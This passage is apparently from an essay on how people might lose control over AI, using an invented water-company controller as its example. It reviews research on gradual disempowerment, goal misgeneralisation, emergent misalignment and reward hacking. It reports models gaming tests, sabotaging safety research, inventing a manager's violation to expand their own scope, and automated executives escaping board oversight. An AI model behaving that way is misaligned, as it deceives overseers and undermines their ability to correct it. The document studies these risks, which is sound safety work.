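The other remedy is to let permissions expire, so that an extension ends unless somebody renews it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose this in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, as part of a wider scheme for handing tasks to AI agents. In high-stakes domains, including critical infrastructure, they would grant access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. The permission would lapse automatically if an agent's record suddenly worsened or its behaviour looked suspicious. An agent that passes part of its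 task to another could pass on only the access needed for that part. The organisation would also write its permission rules as code, so that it could check mathematically whether many grants combined still meet its safety requirements.

This last idea addresses the arithmetic above, and it works if the safety requirement can be stated precisely enough for a computer to check. "No command may empty the reservoir below a third" is easy to state this way, but "The staff must still be able to run the network" is much harder because it depends on facts about people that no permission file contains.

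The pressure controller's task never ends, so its permissions have no natural expiry date and the company would have to choose one. Reviewing each of the controller's twenty permissions once a year, at two days each, would take 40 working days. Reviewing the 190 pairs of permissions, at half a day each, would take another 95. The total of 135 days is more than half of one engineer's working year, for a system the company bought to save labour. The work would also be dull, and after several years in which every renewal was justified, the engineer might renew all the permissions in an afternoon.

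The network also has to stay safe when a permission expires. If the controller loses access to the pumps at midnight, a person has to be there to run them. This is expensive, but it addresses Bainbridge's problem. If the company lets one permission lapse for a week each year, the dispatchers get practice, and the company learns whether it could still manage without that extension. If it can't, that discovery is more useful than a signed renewal form.

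Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures add overhead, and suggest that tasks of low importance, high certainty and short duration skip them, since the checks could otherwise take more effort than the task is worth. This is reasonable for a single task, but it has the same problem as the 1 per cent rule, because each extension in a series could fall below the threshold. They also want trust to grow with an agent's record, so that agents with a high reputation operate with minimal intervention. They worry that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A controller with eight excellent years on the hill would have earned its reputation without inflating it, and under this rule the company would supervise it less just as its dispatchers were losing the ability to replace it. The researchers do mention preserving human skills as a goal that an organisation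 could weigh against cost and speed.

The researchers also propose building a check into the system itself. People in organisations have what management theorists call a zone of indifference, a range of instructions they carry out without thinking about them. Present AI systems have one too, since they comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. The researchers want agents to recognise when a request is permitted but questionable in its context, and to challenge it or ask for human verification. When given access to the tariffs, a controller designed this way might ask whether the committee had agreed. That would be a modest safeguard against people widening the system's scope, although an engineer in a hurry could presumably answer yes even if the committee hadn't.

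### Losing control when no AI gains it

Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it, although in the water company's story the city seems to lose control to the controller. Since they define control in terms of goals, they first separate whoever sets a goal from the system that achieves it. The council sets the goal of safe, affordable water, and its system includes pipes, staff, rules and the controller. To be in control, the council has to meet four requirements.

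The council must be able to set goals and change them later. Its system needs a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The system also needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it, as Ashby's law of requisite variety requires. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the council's.

Each requirement can fail even while the controller only regulates pressure. The council loses the ability to change its goals if every alternative to the present schedule would leave someone without water. The loop fails if the tariff committee receives only average pressures and so never learns that one street has no water at seven. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The company's model was partly in the manual, which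 is out of date, and partly in the knowledge of the two valve operators who retired.

For capacity, the paper distinguishes what a system can do from what it will actually do. The network's hand-operated valves still turn, so in theory the company has the same capacity as before. But if nobody knows when to turn them, they add nothing to what the company will actually do. Alignment fails if the controller keeps the hill's pressure perfect at the expense of the neighbouring district. It also fails if the company's finance department keeps cutting the training budget that the council's goal depends on, although the controller has no part in that failure.

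AI can also weaken people's control by making their surroundings harder to manage. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts that have to deal with large amounts of fabricated evidence and journals that receive large numbers of fake submissions. A water company that finds leaks mainly through complaints could have the same trouble if residents' AI assistants started sending its three clerks 40,000 polished complaints a month. The clerks would no longer be able to tell which street was flooding, and the company would lose some control over its network even though no assistant had gained any.

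The paper also notes that a part of the system with more capacity can counter more disturbances but has more ways to work against the goals of the whole. Rules that prevent this also reduce what the part can do. More capacity can change the goals as well, since people begin to want things that were previously out of reach. The council may never have thought of getting residents to shower at nine o'clock before the controller could set tariffs, but after a few years it may count this among the purposes of the water service. The operators' intended scope then grows along with the system's actual scope, so a rule against exceeding the intended scope becomes less useful every year.

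Chin and colleagues counter the gloomy reading by citing the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people often have to give up control over details to gain control over what they care about. A shepherd with a dog doesn't steer each sheep, but controls the flock better as a result. Delegation is a loss only if it causes one of the four requirements to fail. The paper gives no measure of sufficient reliability, leaving this to whoever sets the goal and to the circumstances. The council can therefore use the paper to decide what to examine, but not to determine the date on which control was lost.

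Safety engineers have a more systematic procedure for that examination. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adapts a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP is a theory of accidents that treats safety as a set of limits within which a system must stay, and an accident as the result of inadequate control over those limits. This idea is close to Rasmussen's boundary. STPA is the procedure for finding how that control could fail.

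To apply the procedure to the water company, analysts would first list the losses to prevent, such as a city without water, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a network that nobody can run by hand. They would then draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back. The committee instructs the company, the company instructs the dispatcher and the engineers, and they instruct the controller, which moves the valves. Next, the analysts would look for unsafe instructions at every level, including instructions that somebody fails to give, gives at the wrong time or stops too soon. An engineer who connects a new valve without scheduling any practice for the dispatchers has given an unsafe instruction, even if the valve works. Finally, the analysts would ask what could cause each unsafe instruction. For example, the dispatcher might not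 take over because the screen shows a pumping schedule that the controller stopped using a year earlier.

Older methods look for broken parts, so they would find little wrong here. The paper stresses that the way the parts are arranged may produce a hazard even when every AI system operates exactly as its developers trained it. It also describes an accumulative form of loss of control, in which small weaknesses build up until an event triggers the failure. The cold week in which the company tries to switch off its controller could be such an event.

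The procedure requires someone to draw the control structure first, and an organisation that has drifted for years may draw the one in its manual instead of the one it now has. The paper's analysis also covers only a simple arrangement with a single controller, during normal operation. The researchers have not yet fully addressed arrangements in which people and AI share the role of controller, as the dispatcher and the regulator do, or those with several AI agents or no single controller.

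## The view that many specialised systems together displace human control

Suppose a city's power company, hospital, largest bank and tax office install specialised systems, as its water company did, and each organisation can still correct its own system or switch it off. Several writers think the city's residents could lose control even though people control each system, because the organisations together would depend less and less on what residents do, buy or think. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their causes, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents rather than one.

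### Targets that people can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that machine learning will help people far more with goals they can measure over short periods than with other goals. A campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Bob can't find out by trial and error whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding the consequences. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing one's wealth on paper and increasing one's control over resources.

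The gap within such pairs can grow as a system gains more options. Suppose the water company gives a program $100,000 and scores it on how far complaints fall. Repairing leaks costs $1,000 per complaint prevented, so the money would prevent 100 complaints. Adding tedious questions to the complaint form costs $50 per complaint prevented, so the same money would prevent 2,000. The program will repair leaks if it can only schedule repair crews, but it will add the questions instead if it can also edit the form.

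The company would probably notice, forbid changes to the form and add a second measure, such as readings from moisture sensors. Christiano expects corrections like this to work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people would need automated help to design the corrections, and they would have to judge that help by a measurable target too. In his story, the same thing happens throughout society. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces make people feel safer by hiding their own failures. There may be no moment when people agree that something has gone wrong, because for some time they really are getting richer.

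Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying today, and that people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The complaint program needs no general ability to do its damage. But his ending requires that human reasoning can no longer compete with automated persuasion and planning, which is a much stronger assumption. A commenter on Ben Pace's summary of the debate about the post points out, citing an exchange between Christiano and the researcher Richard Ngo, that the systems in this part of the story are neither narrow nor "non-agentic". (The second part of Christiano's post concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, as in the argument from local goals.)

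### Companies that trade mainly with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which several technology companies sell software that advises managers on profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities then trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. The automated companies replace their workers, with generous severance pay, and switch to digital currencies that leave regulators little to audit.

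Critch calls this network a "production web". It supplies people with very cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

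Critch wrote three versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand more reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All three end the same way. He calls such a process "agent-agnostic", because the outcome doesn't depend on who carries out which step, and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its managers would achieve little while competition still rewards the others for replacing theirs. The agreement between the three versions isn't evidence for his prediction, since he wrote them all, but it shows that the prediction depends mainly on competitive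 pressure and hardly at all on the order of events.

Other researchers doubted that the story was plausible if the AI systems served their owners. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, thought that the management assistants in it were pursuing the wrong goals, which is the familiar problem of aligning a single system. She added that if each system did serve its owner, owners could ask the systems to work out how to cooperate. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

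Critch replied that the board would already have given up those conversations. In his scenario, the automated executive consults the board regularly at first. The board then decides that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the executive to act without them, even though the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement. The warning is useless because a board that acted on it alone would be at too great a disadvantage.

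Christiano also thought that companies could provide for people while growing almost as fast. Suppose two automated companies earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1 per cent of its profits on supporting people, so it grows by 9.9 per cent a year. After 50 years, the second company is about 96 per cent as large as the first. If it spent 30 per cent of its profits, it would be only a quarter as large, but supporting people might take far less than that in a very productive economy.

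This is a good reply to the claim that competition must leave people destitute, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about meetings, because the delay from consulting people can cost far more than paying them. Waiting for a board's approval slows an automated executive just as waiting for the dispatcher slowed the valve program. Competition might therefore remove people from decisions while letting them keep their dividends. It is uncertain how strong this pressure would be, and Critch acknowledges that competition has raised safety standards in some industries.

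### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On the usual "decisive" account, a superintelligent system causes it in one sudden event. On her "accumulative" account, many smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up past a critical threshold. In her main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations weaken society until some further event causes it to collapse.

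Most of this could happen with specialised systems alone. In the invented city, fraudsters might use AI to send residents false messages from the bank, the hospital and the water company, and residents would reasonably learn to ignore them. One winter the pumps fail, and the water company texts everyone to store water and avoid using a contaminated main. Most people delete the text. The city could have managed either the fraud or the pump failure alone.

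It is hard to explain how a bad winter would lead to a collapse that nobody can reverse. Cities have recovered from much worse, and residents who had deleted a real warning would demand a better warning system. Applying Kasirzadeh's distinction to a real society also requires saying where the threshold lies, which is as hard as locating Rasmussen's safety boundary before an accident.

### Why institutions serve people

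In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human control in which life need not get worse at first. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. Part of the reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other part, which they consider more important and easier to overlook, is that these institutions can't function without people. Because the institutions have always needed human work and thought, nobody has seen how they behave without that need.

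Most people influence what the economy produces by spending money they earn from work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of income in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI can do the same work for less, wages fall, and production follows the preferences of whoever receives the money instead. Companies and workers may also stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

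A state's need for taxes protects people by giving it a financial reason to help them. Suppose a city's economy produces $10 billion a year, of which workers receive $6 billion, and the council taxes all income at 10 per cent. A training scheme that raises wages by 5 per cent adds $300 million to wages and $30 million to tax revenue. If the scheme costs $25 million a year, the council gains from it even if it doesn't care about workers. Then AI doubles the economy to $20 billion while wages fall to $3 billion. The council collects twice as much tax, but the scheme now brings in only $15 million a year, $10 million less than it costs. Residents can still vote for the scheme and the council can easily afford it, but the council no longer has a financial reason of its own to pay for it.

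Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. States also need human police officers, soldiers and judges, who can refuse orders. Automated security forces would remove that check and could make protests easier to predict and suppress.

The argument about culture is that ideas used to need people to spread them. Harmful ideas could still succeed, but communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems. The researchers' early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies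 trained later models partly on this text. Models from other companies now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder to keep influence in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Residents might ask the state to tax the companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but residents would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but decide less and less, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't reliably obtain food, land or energy.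 Either kind can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

### How much work AI would have to take over

The city's five specialised systems are far from displacing human control in this way. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move on to others. Their argument depends on AI that can outcompete people in nearly all cognitive work, leaving them no other tasks to move to.

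A thousand specialised systems could together displace human control without any single general agent, especially if companies built them all on the same general-purpose model and gave each one a different task. Purpose-built machines such as pressure regulators seem much less likely to do this, because engineers would have to build a new one for every task, and people could keep moving to tasks the engineers hadn't reached. So each system can be specialised for its task, but the models inside them probably have to be general.

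People who still have work may do very well in the meantime. In the researchers' simplified model, AI takes over tasks at a steady pace. Wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last tasks. The water company example suggests why. If the company automates everything except the repair of burst pipes, its whole output depends on the repair crews, who can demand higher pay because a strike would stop the supply. They lose this power once a robot can repair pipes. High wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's influence was safe. The council's training scheme would give no early warning either, because it pays for itself as long as total wages stay high.

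### Owners, voters and buyers

Even if AI does nearly all the work, people may still own the companies. Christiano's objection to Critch applies here, because a company that serves its shareholders has no obvious reason to stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich, and class this as relative disempowerment. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when an economy is growing very fast. In his example, England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

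The aristocrats lost power to other people, who owned factories instead of land. Their example suggests that today's owners of wealth may be replaced, but the argument requires AI systems to end up with the wealth themselves, which the example doesn't suggest. For that to happen, companies or courts would have to let AI systems control assets on their own account, which governments could forbid. Ownership also doesn't help residents who don't own shares.

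Residents without shares can still vote, and governments can tax and regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and AI systems would then carry the laws out. The state would also lose less by ignoring voters, since it would no longer need their work. Its incentive to listen to them would plausibly weaken, but incentives aren't the only thing that keeps a democracy in place. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. No country has tested how long they would last if nearly everyone's work became unnecessary.

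Christiano also thinks that companies mostly make things that people ultimately want, and he sees no reason why this should change if AI replaces the people who run them. Companies need buyers, but those buyers don't have to be residents. If a data centre uses 80 per cent of the city's water, households are only a fifth of the water company's business, and in a dry summer it would have good commercial reasons to cut their supply first. A regulator could prevent that, so this objection depends on the one about voting.

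### A society that reacts

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without much opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, and that they leave out the loops that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes, new political movements and changes in what people think AI is for.

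Jedlička supports this with social theory and the history of technology. The historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not it is true. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause a political upheaval long before any AI system was capable of taking control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He doesn't promise that it would end well, and he criticises the gradual accounts partly for overlooking how much serious conflict AI might cause along the way.

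He goes too far when he says that all the feedback in these accounts is harmful. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how states can restrain markets and how cultures can restrain states, and they explain why they expect each remedy to weaken something else. They also explain why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. The companies that gain from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be badly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

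Their predictions therefore rely on competition between countries as well as between companies. A single government could probably keep the human repair crews, the training scheme and the households' water if its economy didn't suffer much as a result. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, and rules that require human oversight of important decisions. They warn that companies and countries have a reason to evade any measure that gives up some of the benefits of AI, and that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan. Jedlička is right that they don't show the evasion would succeed. But his own argument, that history contains many unexpected turns, doesn't show it would fail, because he doesn't argue that those turns favour human control.

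### What 1.5 million conversations can show

The best quantitative evidence concerns individual chatbot users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on the consumer website of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

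They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what the person did next. An example is someone who asks the assistant to write every message to a romantic partner, then sends each one unchanged. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone with GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

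A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with people's, more than 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people hadn't rated as severe.

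The table gives the approximate rates. The figure for severe action distortion comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news report on the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
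| Value judgements | Between the rates for beliefs and actions | 1 in 190 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. When moderate cases are included, the most common kind is people handing over their decisions and actions. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Some users showed signs that distortion had happened, such as writing that they regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted. The true rates of distortion are probably higher, because many people would never return to the chat to report it.

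In most conversations where people delegated actions, they came back for instructions on one decision after another without handing over increasingly important ones. A substantial minority of these conversations did escalate. Conversations that distorted users' beliefs usually grew worse, as users built on each confirmation the assistant gave them.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This is a small example of the problem Christiano described, since a company can count thumbs-up ratings more easily than it can measure whether a conversation helped someone think. Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings might also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know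 why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed.

None of this measures whether a society is losing control. The researchers saw only single conversations from one company's consumer product, so they couldn't follow a person over a year. The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* also doesn't require anyone to be misled. If a bank replaced its accountants with an accurate program, the accountants would lose their income and their influence over the bank, yet the program's conversations might all be rated "none". Conversely, thousands of people could let a chatbot write their love letters without affecting who makes the laws.

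Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone. If such teams win because they are faster, and their members let the assistant make the value judgements, important work could come to reflect people's values less even while people still hold the jobs. Testing this hypothesis would require workplace data. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would bear on it more directly, including the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how hard new laws have become for people to read.

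## Does training on a narrow task produce wider goals?

The theory of instrumental goals leaves open which goal a system has after training and whether it will seek more control. Researchers can study both questions by training systems on a narrow task and checking what else changes.

In the water network, a controller that operates the neighbour's valves may still pursue only steady pressure on the hill and be using the valves as a wider *means* to that goal. Or training may have given it a wider *goal*, such as steady pressure everywhere or control of as many valves as possible. An engineer could tell which by shutting the main between the districts, so that the neighbour's valves no longer affect the hill. Once the controller learned of the change, it would stop operating those valves if they were only a means, but carry on if it had a wider goal.

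The difference affects which remedies work. The company can discourage the controller from using wider means by lowering its score for each outside valve it uses. If the controller pursues something other than its score, this penalty has no effect, at least until further training.

### When the learned goal differs from the trained one

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. An agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still made their way skilfully to the end of the level and generally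 ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin, and the agents had learned to go right. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its score should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference.

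Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better when coins were placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. But designers can only make this kind of change if they know which coincidence to remove from training, such as the coin always being on the right. In a real task, nobody may have noticed the coincidence.

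Going right is a different goal from reaching the coin, but not a wider one. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games comes closer to scope expansion. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory display.

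Here a means had become a goal. Similarly, a controller trained on simulated networks where every extra valve steadied the pressure might learn to acquire valves, and keep acquiring them in a network where half of them make no difference. However, the game agents couldn't learn from the new levels during the test, so the test couldn't distinguish a lasting goal from a habit that a little more training would remove.

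Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating a memorised routine. They compared how well two models predicted a system's path: an agent heading for some destination and a device following fixed rules. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for one that failed when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger settings.

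### Flawed code and unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

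The original experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same flawed code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on whether the assistant's behaviour had an innocent explanation.

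The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

A broad change after narrow training doesn't establish that the model acquired a goal. The tests mostly consist of single answers to questions, and a model that had picked up a villain's manner of speaking would do as badly on them as one that was pursuing a goal. Another possibility is that the training weakened restraints the model already had. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), which fits this explanation, though they note that such models may simply be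 more sensitive to any further training. A controller with weaker restraints might well take over valves it would otherwise have left alone, but it would still be doing so to keep the pressure steady.

Replications in 2026 have made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on the flawed code raised the rate of deceptive answers by 23.1 percentage points. They then trained 12 open models twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs, and three others showed it in one. The bad behaviour also tended to appear late, after the models had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill.

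*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that susceptibility to misalignment spans almost the full range of its measure and is lowest in the two newest models. In two of the eight, general ability fell by more than five points, which can lower a model's score without any change in its inclinations. Seemingly trivial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again.

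Dubiński and colleagues found that a clean test result can be misleading. They trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the supposedly harmless educational dataset, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they rephrased the questions to resemble the training data, adding a line about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. With the same change, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3 per cent. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth flawed code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversations. It seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for answers in a programming format.

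For the water company, this applies only to a controller built on a general-purpose model. If engineers trained such a model on old control-room logs in which operators routinely concealed faults, it might become less honest about staffing as well as pressure, perhaps only when a question looked like a log entry. A purpose-built regulator cannot answer questions about staffing or other unrelated subjects, so the effect could not spread to them.

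### Cheating that spreads

Developers are unlikely to train a controller on deliberately bad answers, but they may reward bad behaviour without noticing. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. This widens the model's means rather than its goal, because it still pursues the score but in a way the designers didn't intend.

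Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reports that models that learned to cheat on programming exercises from the company's own training also began to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The researchers then changed the instructions during training to describe cheating as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The models still cheated, but they no longer developed the other misbehaviour.

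In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They collected 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into one score, where higher is worse. Cheating models that had not received the inoculating instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in separate runs. Models that had received it also cheated, but they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

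One of the ten measures is closely related to scope expansion. The model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. A model that then invents a violation is trying to widen its own scope at a person's expense, although the scenario supplies both the motive and the opportunity.

Rewarding cheating seems to have taught the models what kind of assistant they were supposed to be, and they then misbehaved in whatever way each test allowed. The inoculating instruction supports this reading because it left the cheating and its reward in place and changed only what the cheating implied about the assistant. If the reading is right, the models learned something broader than a new method but less specific than a goal of gaining influence or control.

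Other attempts have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran a similar study with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Their models showed little misalignment to begin with and the error bars were fairly wide, so the comparison is hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without severe misbehaviour. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models showed signs of recognising the gap between the test and the real task before sustained cheating began, and these signs increased along with misbehaviour elsewhere. They might be a useful early warning, although their link to misbehaviour is only a correlation.

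Inoculation also has limits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that explained the falsehoods. Repeating that instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time, even in the version of the experiment closest to Anthropic's training method. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. When questioned, the model approved of cheating and defended that view in debate. But after it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without the documents. A system's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

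### Predictors that change what they predict

A system can also find wider means of raising its score even when its designers measured exactly what they intended. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a program that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. The researchers use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes.

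In one very small test, a program predicts two numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if only that round counts. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, this lowers the expected squared error in the next round by 1, about four times the amount it added.

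An ordinary learner, which adjusts itself after each round's error, passed the test by continuing to predict zero. The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many copies learn side by side and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to use the trick, although the researchers had changed only the method of choosing between learners and kept the same measure of success. This is direct evidence for the earlier worry about judging one-day water controllers by a year's record.

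The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate sooner, and the readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so a test of a weak system would have missed it. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence. That worked in the small tests, with some exceptions, but not in the news simulation. Because they designed the simulation so that articles change readers, it can't show how strongly real recommendations do.

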